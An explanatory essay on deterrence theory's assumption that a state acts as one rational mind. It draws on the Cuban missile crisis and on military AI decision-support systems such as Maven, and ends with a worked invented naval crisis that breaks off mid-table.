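# The unitary rational actor assumption and crisis decisions shared between people and AI systems

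## What does deterrence theory assume when it treats a state as one mind?

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect more harm than gain from acting. The term is used mainly in military strategy, where a state threatens to retaliate against an attack and hopes never to carry out the threat. American scholars built most of the modern theory in the two decades after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) traces its premises further back, to the realist tradition in international relations, which treats states as self-interested, rational units with no authority above them.

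Most deterrence theory treats a state as a unitary rational actor, meaning a single decision-maker with consistent preferences that chooses the option with the best expected outcome. Strategists know that a government consists of thousands of people, but they usually argue that a theory may treat the state as one mind as long as its predictions hold (the "as-if" defence).

Armed forces have begun to use AI decision-support systems, which creates a new difficulty for that simplification. These systems use machine learning to assess a situation or propose options to people who are formally free to refuse. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, lists recommendations, scenario modelling and even the delegation of decisions to AI agents among current and likely near-term uses. A state's actions in a crisis may then result from a decision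 chain, a sequence of sensing, assessment, recommendation, approval and execution divided between people and machines. How such a chain might affect deterrence theory depends on the role the unitary actor assumption plays in it.

### Two assumptions in one phrase

"Unitary" means that the state has one set of preferences, one body of information and one point of choice. The political scientist Graham Allison (1968) gave the classic formulation in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calling it the rational policy model, or Model I. It treats government action as the choice of one rational agent, the nation, with one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives and one estimate of the consequences of each. Everything officials do about a problem counts as one choice among outcomes, though a historian might see a long series of partial choices.

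Allison set out Model I to criticise it, and he offered two rival models based on the government's organisations and its internal bargaining. He still thought the case that suited Model I best was a crisis decision, in which a small group of men faces an ultimate threat to the nation. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, concluded that all three models needed substantial reformulation, but Model I is still a convenient statement of what most strategists assume.

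"Rational" means that the actor has consistent preferences and chooses by expected value, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, explains consistency with a traveller who must be able to rank London, Singapore and Cairo in every pairwise comparison. She must also be able to rank gambles, such as Singapore for certain against a 20 percent chance of London and an 80 percent chance of Cairo. Ranking gambles matters most for deterrence, because an attack is a gamble that could end in victory or retaliation.

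Unity and rationality can each exist without the other. A dictator whose preferences change from morning to evening is unitary but not rational. Ministers with consistent preferences may each be rational, but if they want different things, their cabinet may not be unitary. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) instead counted a group's failure to act "like a single entity" as one kind of irrationality, alongside disorderly values, faulty calculation and an inability to receive messages. It seems better to keep unity and rationality separate here, because every person and machine in a decision chain might calculate very well while the chain still lacks a single point of choice.

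A state can be rational in this sense without having good aims or calm leaders. Zagare and Kilgour point out that in a standard model of missile war neither state gives any weight to ethics or law. Schelling claimed only that it is productive to build theory as if the participants were cool-headed, and he said outright that they are not entirely so. He also denied that rationality is always an advantage. In his example, a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

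Critics have challenged both the assumption that a state is unitary and the assumption that it is rational. In *Rational Deterrence Theory*, the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein list what theorists generally assume about a would-be attacker, including that it is instrumentally rational and free of domestic constraints. Assuming that it has no domestic constraints is close to assuming that it is unitary. Lebow and Stein argue that case studies contradict all of these assumptions, and that leaders sometimes calculate in the way the theory describes but then act contrary to its predictions.

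### The deterrence inequality

Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, puts the basic idea as a comparison: one actor deters another by convincing it that the expected punishment outweighs the expected value of the action. The expected punishment has two parts, how much it would hurt and how probable it is. Take a challenger, meaning a state that is thinking of upsetting the status quo, and let p be the probability it assigns to a response. It holds back if

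value of the status quo > (1 − p) × gain + p × punishment

where "punishment" is a negative number, the overall result for the challenger if it acts and the defender responds. Set the status quo at 0, the gain at +10 and the punishment at −40. The right-hand side is then 10(1 − p) − 40p, or 10 − 50p, which falls below zero as soon as p exceeds 0.2. A challenger with these values stays put if it expects a response more than one time in five. The threat can be quite doubtful and still work, because the punishment is four times the size of the prize.

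Changing one number at a time shows the different ways in which a defender can succeed or fail.

| Case | Response probability above which the challenger holds back |
|---|---|
| Original values (0, +10, −40) | 0.20 |
| Gain of +5 instead of +10 | 0.11 |
| Punishment of −80 instead of −40 | 0.11 |
| Status quo worth −5 instead of 0 | 0.30 |
| Challenger sees a 10 percent risk of the same punishment even if it holds back | 0.28 |

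The second and third rows correspond to the two standard kinds of threat. Schaub (2009) calls a threat to reduce the benefits of defiance "denial" and a threat to increase the penalties for it "punishment". With these numbers, halving the benefits helps the defender exactly as much as doubling the penalties.

The last two rows concern the left-hand side of the inequality. Schelling warned that a potential enemy without a tolerable recourse may react like a trapped lion, and a challenger that finds the status quo painful needs a stronger threat to deter it. He also held that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy the enemy if it complies. A challenger that expects to suffer whatever it does has less reason to hold back.

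If the punishment is nuclear and scored at −1,000, the threshold drops to just under 1 percent, so even a slight chance of retaliation should deter an attack. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says a core assumption of nuclear deterrence is that decision-makers can rank their preferences rationally and act accordingly. It objects that people tend to treat unlikely events as practically impossible. A leader who treats a 2 percent chance of retaliation as zero will attack even though the inequality predicts restraint.

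Every number in the inequality is the challenger's own estimate, and defenders often misjudge these estimates. Jervis recalls that Theodore Roosevelt once threatened to send troops into a Cuban internal conflict if the fighting damaged American property. Both Cuban factions believed that an American intervention would help them, so they counted the threatened punishment as a benefit and began harassing Americans. Before Pearl Harbor, Japan's leaders had no doubt that the United States would fight, but many of them underestimated the punishment because they expected a limited war and then a settlement. Jervis also remarks that nobody could have coerced Pol Pot, the Cambodian dictator, by threatening to destroy his cities. Pol Pot could be indifferent to his cities and still be rational in the theory's sense, but a threat against him would have had to target something he valued.

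### What unity supplies

The inequality has one p, one gain and one punishment, so it already assumes one mind that holds all three. For a threat to work in practice, three things have to happen in order, and at each step the theory assumes unity where it would otherwise need an argument.

A threat can deter only if its target receives it. Schelling makes this point about children, who must be able to hear a threat "through the din and noise" and understand it. A threat to a state might arrive as a diplomatic note, a speech or a movement of ships, and a different office may notice each one. When deterrence theory treats the state as one mind, it assumes that whatever reaches any part of the state has reached the whole.

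Whoever receives the threat then has to weigh it. Suppose a foreign ministry has read the defender's note and puts p at 0.5, while the naval staff, who have not read it, put p at 0.1. With the original values, the ministry expects an attack to be worth −15 and the naval staff expect +5. An outside analyst who averages the two estimates gets p = 0.3 and an expected value of −5, and concludes that the state is deterred. But nobody in the capital holds that average view, and if the naval staff make the final decision, the attack goes ahead.

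Deterrence theory also assumes that the decision-maker's choice controls the forces. Schelling observes that a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary who is "too weak to enforce his will on those he represents". Such a leader may believe the threat, work through the inequality correctly and decide to hold back, but the forces may attack anyway. The inequality predicts the leader's decision, and it predicts what the forces will do only if the leader and the forces are assumed to be one actor.

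The standard models build in all of this. Zagare and Kilgour describe how theorists came to represent a nuclear crisis by the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each side likes winning best, then mutual restraint, then giving way, and likes a crash least. The players are State A and State B. Each car has one driver, who sees the other car, decides what to do and turns the wheel, so people who use the game never have to ask whether the same person does all three. More applied work also uses single actors. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) modelled the deterrence of limited nuclear use with a decision tree that follows one attacker with one set of perceptions of the defender.

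The theory must also treat the defender as one mind, because p is a belief about what the defender will do. Jervis asks whether a reputation for resolve attaches to a leader, a regime or a country. If a president acts boldly, do other governments expect the same of his successor? Jervis found neither good theory nor solid evidence on the point. A strict reading of the unitary assumption would assign the reputation to the country without such evidence, which is a good reason to be wary of that reading.

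### From the act back to the aim

Strategists use this assumption to predict what a state will do from what it wants, but they also use it to infer what a state wants from what it has done. If a nation performed an action, the analyst assumes that the action was the best available means to some set of goals and tries to identify them. Allison thought that Model I got its explanatory power from this inference.

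He gives the example of Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two specialists on the Soviet Union who tried to explain why Moscow put missiles in Cuba in 1962. They tested each objective that the Soviet leaders might have had against the details of the deployment. They rejected the idea that the Soviets only wanted to probe American intentions, because a probe would not have needed the intermediate-range missiles, which were more expensive and more visible than the medium-range ones also being installed. This argument is good if a single planner chose the whole package, but much weaker if different offices chose different parts.

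Allison illustrates Model I by explaining the American response. President Kennedy's advisers considered six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike and a naval blockade. On this account, the United States chose the blockade because it was firm but not rash, it left the next move to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and it meant that any clash would happen in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was strongest. Under Model I, the explanation is complete once the analyst has shown that the blockade was the best means to the American goal.

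The inequality limits what an analyst can infer from an attack. Suppose that a challenger attacks and everyone agrees that the punishment was worth −40 and the status quo 0. If the analyst knows that the prize was worth 10 to the challenger, they can conclude that it put the probability of a response, p, below 0.2. If they know instead that the challenger expected a response half the time, they can conclude that it valued the prize at more than 40. The analyst can't work out both numbers from one attack, so they need other evidence for one of them. The inference also rests on a more basic assumption, that the challenger had a single p and a single value for the prize.

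Allison compares the analyst to someone who watches a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. The moves could come from one player following a plan or from a loose alliance whose members each move their own pieces by routine, though the viewer would naturally guess that there is one player. This ambiguity matters in a crisis, when a government that sees an adversary's bombers disperse has to decide within hours what the adversary intends. The government reads costly signals (acts that would be too great a sacrifice for a state without the claimed resolve) on the assumption that whoever made the sacrifice also holds the intention.

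### When the work is divided

Adding a machine to the decision chain does not by itself violate the "rational" half of the assumption, because the formal definition never required a human being. Amadae quotes historians of the Cold War who found that theorists counted computers as "rational actors", along with business firms, chess players, the mafia and nuclear superpowers. She considers this a defect because it leaves a theory of choice in which nobody needs to understand the problem. Still, software that ranks outcomes consistently and weights them by probability fits the definition at least as well as a tired minister does.

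The "unitary" half of the assumption is more open to challenge. One program might use intercepted messages and satellite images to estimate how the defender will respond, and a second might recommend an action based on that estimate. An officer with a few minutes to decide might then approve the action, and automated systems would carry it out. Different people and machines would receive the threat, weigh it and act on it, and none of them would need to have all the numbers in the inequality. It would be unclear whose calculation the defender has to influence to change the outcome, and whose intention, if anyone's, a movement of forces reveals.

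## How did the assumption fare when only people made the decisions?

Governments divided crisis work among thousands of people long before they gave any of it to software. Allison's two alternatives to Model I start from this division of work. In Model II the actors are organisations, such as navies and intelligence agencies, which follow their own routines. In Model III they are individual officials who bargain with one another. Allison applied both models to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which began when American spy planes photographed the Soviet missiles and ended, after several days of blockade, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them.

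### Routines and bargains

A navy can coordinate thousands of people only if most of them do what they have practised. Allison observes that the eleven players in a football team can't each do whatever seems best at the moment, so the quarterback calls a play they have all rehearsed. Under Model II, political leaders are like the quarterback. They can choose among an organisation's existing routines and adjust them a little, but they can't invent a new one during a crisis. An analyst predicting what an organisation will do tomorrow should therefore start from what it is doing today.

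Routines limited Kennedy's options before he chose among them. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) recounts the air strike that the president's advisers (the "ExCom") considered in the first week of the crisis. The Air Force had no plan for destroying only the missiles, only one for bombing Cuba in support of an invasion, so it talked about some 500 sorties when there were only about 40 known missile sites. It had also classified the missiles as mobile, so its commander wouldn't guarantee that a strike would hit them all. Kennedy settled on the blockade that week, and civilian experts didn't find out until the following week that the missiles were not mobile.

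Model II can also explain odd details of an opponent's behaviour. Soviet crews built the missile sites in Cuba in their usual pattern. An analyst using Model I would ask what purpose the pattern served. But Bendor and Hammond point out that the crews may simply have been following a routine, though there may also have been sound engineering reasons for the pattern.

In Model III, officials hold different jobs and often want different things. An air force chief and a secretary of state will see different dangers in the same photograph. Allison summed up the officials' motives in the slogan "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that an official's job predicts the policy he will support. Each official has some power over what happens next, and Allison borrowed the word "resultant" from physics for the outcome of their bargaining. When several people pull a cart with ropes at different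 angles, it may move in a direction that none of them chose.

### 27 October 1962

On the most dangerous Saturday of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking for a way out, but three incidents that neither had ordered could have led to war.

That morning, Soviet radar crews in Cuba tracked an American U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane. Moscow had given no order to shoot it down. Two Soviet generals on the island, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, tried to reach their commander, Issa Pliyev, and failed. They expected an American attack very soon, and they themselves gave the order to fire. The missile killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

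Kennedy's advisers assumed that Moscow had ordered the plane shot down and took it as a deliberate escalation, which is the natural inference for anyone who treats the Soviet Union as one mind. The ExCom had decided to fire on a Cuban anti-aircraft missile base if a plane was shot down, but Krasner notes that Kennedy overrode the decision. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, reprimanded the officers in Cuba for acting hastily. Khrushchev wrote to Fidel Castro the next day as though Cuban gunners had shot the plane down. Either he didn't know who in his own forces had fired or he preferred not to admit it.

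Another U-2 had left Alaska to collect radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, was navigating by the stars when the northern lights caused him to lose his way near the North Pole, and he flew into Soviet airspace over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. American fighters, armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles under the alert procedures then in force, took off from Alaska to escort him home. The White House had not decided on any of this. When Kennedy heard, he said that there was always somebody "who doesn't get the word", which Bendor and Hammond quote as an example of how hard it is to coordinate people even when they share a goal.

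Khrushchev complained about the flight in his letter of 28 October, which also announced that he would withdraw the missiles. He asked whether it was a provocation and warned that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied that the pilot had made a navigational error and promised to prevent another.

The third incident involved B-59, a Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo aboard. American destroyers had found it near Cuba and were dropping practice depth charges, small explosives used to signal a submarine to surface. Washington had informed Moscow of this signal, but Soviet submarine captains later said nobody had passed the message on to them. B-59 had been out of radio contact, and its crew was suffering from heat and foul air. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, Captain Valentin Savitsky concluded that war might already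 have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped calm him, and B-59 surfaced.

Orlov told this story publicly about forty years later, and other veterans have disputed parts of it, so historians can't be sure how close Savitsky came to firing. Either way, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev did anything to resolve the incident. The Americans didn't know about the torpedo, and Moscow was unaware of what was happening to the submarine.

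Jervis thinks the US Navy's harassment of Soviet submarines probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue. If so, the Navy put pressure on them that nobody had planned. Jervis is only partly right to call the harassment unauthorised. In recordings of the ExCom's meeting on 24 October, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, explains the practice depth charges to President Kennedy. Kennedy knew the procedure in general but had no say in how the destroyers used it on B-59.

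An analyst who inferred each government's aims from its acts would have misread all of these incidents. Moscow did not choose to kill Anderson, and Washington did not send a plane to Siberia to frighten anyone. Model II fits much better, because officers were applying standing procedures in circumstances their leaders had not foreseen. Model I did well only on the decisions that reached Kennedy and Khrushchev. When they learned of the U-2 incidents, both men held back, much as the deterrence inequality would predict for leaders facing an enormous punishment.

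### How much did the bureaucracy matter?

Allison's critics thought he had underrated both the president and the rational actor model. Krasner argued that a president has power over the other bargainers because he appoints them, decides whose advice he hears and influences their budgets. These officials tend to share his values, and he can dismiss them if they don't. Bureaucracies make policy on their own mainly when he isn't paying attention, and what he pays attention to depends on his values.

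Krasner also denied that ExCom members' jobs had predicted their opinions. The military urged force, as one would expect from its role, but McNamara began by calling for diplomacy. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, favoured an air strike though he held no office. The political scientists Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, writing in a roundtable introduced by Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, report that Jervis likewise found that officials' jobs did not predict their views on Berlin, the Korean War or Cuba.

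Krasner thought the most important decision of the crisis was to reject both inaction and purely diplomatic protest. In his view, only the president could make that decision, and another president might have chosen differently. Krasner and Allison also explained the delay in discovering the missiles differently. Ten days passed between the decision to fly a U-2 over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles. Allison blamed a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over who should control the flights, but Krasner attributed only five of the ten days to the quarrel and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather.

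Krasner had a political reason for insisting on this. Voters can hold a president responsible only if he could have acted otherwise, and a theory in which the bureaucracy decides gives him an excuse. But Krasner found Allison more convincing on how officials carried out decisions. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade line in from 800 miles to 500 to give Khrushchev more time, and Allison suggested that the ships had not moved promptly. Krasner also conceded that a president who is short of time may have to accept options he would otherwise send back for revision.

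That concession matters because Kennedy spent nearly all his time on the crisis and followed the movements of individual ships, yet still learned of some events only after they had happened. Attention can give a leader control over what he knows about, but he can't attend to a submarine captain's reasoning when nobody has told him the captain is in trouble.

Bendor and Hammond focused more on the logic of the models than on Kennedy's power. They thought Allison had made Model I too weak for a fair comparison with his other models, because it left out uncertainty and largely ignored how the other state would respond. Their example is a game in which the United States inspects Cuba either intensively or casually and the Soviet Union either installs missiles or refrains. If the Americans inspect intensively, the Soviets prefer to refrain. If the Soviets refrain, the Americans prefer to save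 effort and inspect casually. But casual inspection makes the Soviets want to install the missiles, which makes intensive inspection worthwhile again.

Neither side can settle on one action, so in equilibrium (where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone) each acts at random with a fixed probability. With their numbers, intensive inspection is worth +1 to the United States if there are missiles and −1 if there are none, while casual inspection is worth −1 and +2. Let p be the probability that the Soviets install missiles. The two kinds of inspection are equally good when

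p − (1 − p) = −p + 2(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.6. An American analyst who knew every payoff still couldn't say whether there would be missiles in Cuba. Unpredictable behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a state lacks a single mind, since two perfectly unitary states can be unpredictable to each other.

They also rejected the idea that organisations with simple rules behave simply. For example, a rule might set the next value of x at 3.7 × x × (1 − x). Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and most people who saw only these numbers would think them random. The formula is only an illustration, but an adversary with a navy's entire rulebook might still fail to predict what the navy would do.

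Bendor and Hammond thought Model III had the opposite fault from Model I, because it included so many variables that it could explain almost anything. They thought it also neglected hierarchy. They saw little sign of real bargaining in the ExCom, and nothing in Allison's evidence to suggest that the blockade was a compromise forced on Kennedy. People who want the same thing may still argue bitterly about how to get it, as the advisers seem to have done. Allison later revised his book with the historian Philip Zelikow, but Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition failed to solve some of the original's conceptual problems.

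Together, these objections weaken Model III more than Model II. The ExCom looks like a group of advisers around one decision-maker, which is fairly close to what deterrence theory assumes. But the events over Siberia and beneath the Caribbean still need an organisational explanation.

### Accidents and safeguards

Bendor and Hammond argued that an organisation can be much more reliable than its parts. If n teams work independently on the same task, and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three teams with a 90 percent chance each, that comes to 99.9 percent. The US Navy used this approach when it had several teams develop the same key component of its Polaris missile.

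The political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that nuclear safety worked in this way. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where trouble spreads faster than people can intervene. Sagan thought the American nuclear forces fit this description. He added that military units have their own interests and may hide mistakes to protect themselves, which keeps the wider organisation from learning.

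Backup systems may not help, because one fault can disable several of them and each new safeguard adds parts that can fail. If there is a 5 percent chance that a single fault stops all three teams, the probability of success falls from 99.9 percent to about 95 percent, and adding a fourth or fifth team would barely improve it.

Sagan found examples in the missile crisis itself. On 26 October the Air Force launched an intercontinental missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, in a test scheduled before the crisis that nobody had cancelled. It had meanwhile put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base. Two days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. The air defence command waited for an explosion, but none occurred. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon.

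None of this led to a nuclear war, and optimists can cite the same record as evidence that the safeguards worked. We can't infer from Sagan's cases how probable a disaster was, but they show that some of the events most likely to start a war in 1962 had nothing to do with anyone's calculation of costs and benefits. For example, a stronger American threat to retaliate would not have reduced the danger from the radar tape.

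### Does the theory need to describe how leaders think?

In January 1989 the journal *World Politics* published a debate about whether findings like these counted against deterrence theory. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, defended the theory in as-if terms, arguing that it predicts only what a state does and doesn't describe what goes on in a leader's head. Their analogy was the tennis champion Steffi Graf, who played as if she were solving equations in Newtonian physics, though she wasn't. On this view, historians don't refute the theory by showing that a cabinet was confused or emotional.

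Achen and Snidal also objected to how critics chose their cases. Suppose that 100 governments consider an attack and the defenders' threats deter 90 of them. The other ten attack, and historians document the crises that follow. A scholar who studies crises will find ten failures of deterrence and no successes, even though deterrence worked nine times out of ten. Achen and Snidal thought case studies were useful for suggesting theories but poorly suited to testing them.

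Lebow and Stein replied in *Rational Deterrence Theory* that the theory needs its assumptions to predict anything. It assumes, for example, that would-be attackers seek gains and like taking risks, but Lebow and Stein found such attackers relatively uncommon. It also assumes that governments can correctly tell whether they are challengers or defenders. In 1962 Khrushchev could see his missiles as protecting Cuba, which US-backed Cuban exiles had tried to invade the year before, while Kennedy saw them as a challenge. Lebow and Stein also complained that the theory doesn't specify when it applies, and they described it as about "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments".

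Their point about gain-seekers is a stronger objection to one common version of the theory than to the inequality. Jervis (1988) argued in *War and Misperception* that states usually go to war because they fear what will happen if they don't. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army estimated a 50% chance of victory and its navy expected to lose half its forces. Japan attacked anyway because its military position was getting worse. The inequality already covers such a case, because the status quo can be given a low value.

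Achen and Snidal could cite the broad pattern of the Cold War as support. Neither superpower attacked the other, and in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 both leaders stepped back when the danger became obvious. Lebow and Stein could cite the origins of that crisis. Khrushchev sent the missiles although the United States had many more nuclear weapons, and it isn't obvious that careful calculation would have led him to do so. Neither argument is decisive. Luck could also explain the absence of a nuclear war, and Kennedy's clearest public warnings could hardly have deterred Khrushchev's decision to deploy the missiles, because they came in September 1962, months after he had made it.

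The tennis analogy has a weakness too. Graf played as if she knew physics because she had hit hundreds of thousands of balls and seen where they landed. No government has had that kind of practice at nuclear crises, so there is less reason to expect its behaviour to match the equations.

The as-if defence also works better for rationality than for unity. Achen and Snidal could set aside the ExCom's confusion because what mattered was Kennedy's final choice. The generals in Cuba are harder to set aside, because there the state did something its leader had not chosen. The theory's broad prediction of restraint still held that weekend, but partly because Kennedy and Khrushchev had time to deal with acts they had not ordered.

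### Why the leaders could catch up

Everyone in the chain had reason to dread a nuclear war. Jervis wrote that because leaders knew how destructive a superpower war would be, it was hard to see how the kinds of misjudgment that had caused earlier wars could cause one. That fear gave Kennedy a motive to doubt his first reading of the U-2 incident, and it may have helped Arkhipov on B-59. But Jervis did not think the fear made the superpowers safe, because leaders could still mistake a dangerous policy for a safe one, or decide that war was inevitable and that striking first would limit the damage.

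Events also moved slowly enough for people to change their minds. Ships needed days to reach the blockade line, and Krasner records that the Navy let the first Soviet ship through without stopping it, on the president's direct orders. But the slowness also caused problems. A long letter from Khrushchev on 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and the message about depth charges seems never to have reached the submarines. The following year, the two governments set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline", so that their leaders could communicate faster, though neither government had much wish for its forces to act faster.

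A leader could also usually halt an act or disown it. Kennedy called off the retaliation for Anderson's death and admitted that Maultsby had blundered, and Malinovsky reprimanded the officers in Cuba. Such an apology works only if the other side believes that a subordinate can make a mistake. Governments often find that hard to believe, because people tend to see others' behaviour as more calculated than it is. But in 1962 both leaders had commanded people who misunderstood or exceeded their orders, and Kennedy's remark about the man who doesn't get the word suggests that he found the explanation familiar.

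No leader could halt anything on B-59, so the restraint had to come from the men aboard. Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was there because he had to sail on one of its boats. Two of the four submarines the brigade sent to Cuba carried neither him nor the brigade's commander.

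## How does a crisis decision pass through AI advice, human approval and automated execution?

On 27 October 1962, people made every judgment in the decision chain, from reading the radar screens in Cuba to ordering the shot that killed Major Anderson. Armed forces now give parts of that work to software. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users. Maven mainly helps people find and strike targets, but a decision chain for a naval crisis would go through much the same stages: sensing, data fusion, threat assessment, generation and ranking of options, approval, execution and feedback.

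### From sensors to a list of options

Drones and satellites collect far more pictures than people can look at. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites. Computer-vision software therefore screens the images first, drawing a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The software's ability to recognise a target depends on the images developers used to train it, long before any crisis. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers working with Maven noticed one algorithm did worse when the weather changed. The developers improved it, but they normally worked in 90-day cycles, much longer than the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis.

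Fusion means combining the sources into one picture. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. The software now puts everything on one map, and people check what looks odd. Engineers choose in advance which sources to connect and how to match reports that may concern the same object. A ten-year-old database entry can look as reliable on the map as a photograph taken this morning.

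Threat assessment means judging what the objects on the map are and what they may do. Maven gives possible targets a confidence score, according to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, can also search thousands of detections for patterns and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Analysts review the results, but commanders may have set the minimum score beforehand.

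Israel's Lavender system picked out suspected fighters in Gaza. Early press reports claimed that operators had only seconds to check each name. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when forces may fire. If so, the commanders had made a large part of each decision before any operator saw a name.

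Once a person has accepted a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks ways to strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. Designers choose such criteria in advance, and these three measure how easily forces could carry out a strike, not how an adversary would respond. One argument for the blockade in 1962 was that it left the next move to Khrushchev. Ranking the options by time to strike would have placed the air strike above the blockade, which would not have appeared at all if the list included only strikes.

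### Approval, execution and feedback

The request then goes to the approver, the person who must consent to it. Maven passes it up the chain of command, and the officer who receives it can order the strike or seek further approval. Lawyers and commanders have already written the rules of engagement and decided who may approve what. The approver sees a summary of all the earlier stages and usually can't repeat them.

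In Maven, the user orders the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work had previously required eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. Each transfer took time but gave somebody another chance to notice a mistake. People still fire most weapons after the order, but navies have long had automatic defences such as the American Phalanx gun, which can shoot at incoming missiles without a separate human command for each one. Engineers and commanders decide beforehand which speeds and courses make an object a target.

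Drones and satellites then record the result, and Maven stores the damage assessments for the next round. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, sees the greatest risk at this stage. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that checking the answer afterwards matters most. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog, recently surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed the early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

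### In the loop, on the loop and predelegation

A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person consents, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. If the person does nothing, for example because the officer on duty has fainted, only the second system fires.

Predelegation is authority that a leader gives a subordinate or a machine in advance to use force when stated conditions are met. A captain whose orders allow him to shoot back at an attacker has this authority. By most accounts, the local commanders who would have received launch authority from Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear system, had it too. Any weapon with a human on the loop also relies on predelegation, because somebody must have authorised it to fire when nobody objects.

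Experts use terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, describes a human on the loop as someone who supervises an algorithm's recommendations, a description that could also cover cases where nothing happens without that person's consent. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. An assurance that a human is in the loop is therefore hard to interpret until the speaker explains what happens if that human does not respond.

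### An invented crisis at sea

In an invented crisis, State B's warships approach an island that State A controls. State A's AI system combines radar tracks, radio intercepts and satellite pictures and estimates a 0.8 probability that the approach is hostile. Two years earlier, State A's navy set the threshold for recommending a strike at 0.75, so the system recommends one. An officer has 90 seconds to refuse. If she does not, State A's interceptor missiles, which can hit ships as well as aircraft, fire automatically. The officer is on the loop, and State A's leaders have predelegated the authority to fire.

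The threshold of 0.75 contains a judgment about costs. If p is the probability that the ships are hostile, a strike is the better choice on average when

p × cost of failing to stop an attack > (1 − p) × cost of a needless strike

Suppose State A's planners thought a needless strike three times as bad as failing to stop an attack. The threshold for advising a strike would then be p = 0.75. Had they thought it nine times as bad, the threshold would have been 0.9, and the same reading of 0.8 would have produced advice to wait. A president might well care more about avoiding a war this week than the planners did two years ago, but the threshold will stay the same unless someone changes it.

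The figure of 0.8 also depends on earlier choices about the training data. Suppose half of the approaches in that data were hostile, and the pattern on the sensors was four times as common in hostile approaches as in innocent ones. The odds of hostility are then 4 to 1, which gives 0.8. But if only one real approach in twenty is hostile, the same pattern gives odds of 4 to 19, or about 0.17. State A's navy can't easily find out which proportion is right, because real attacks are rare and a crisis may make them more likely than peacetime records suggest.

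If the interceptors fire, the surviving ships will probably speed up, switch on their targeting radars and call for help. State A's system may treat this as further evidence of hostility and raise its next estimate to 0.95, even if State B had sent the ships on a routine patrol. The new data would be accurate, but the ships would mostly be reacting to State A's strike.

### How a deadline can change the rule

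Now suppose State A rewrites the rule so that the interceptors fire only if the officer presses a button. This formally puts her in the loop, but to check the recommendation she has to look at the radar track, read the intercepts and perhaps call another ship. Assume she can finish within 90 seconds only one time in five, and that a finished check catches 90 percent of wrong recommendations and never rejects a right one. The result then depends on what she does when she can't finish the check in time.

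| Rule and habit | Wrong recommendations that end in a strike | Right recommendations that end in a strike |
|---|---|---|
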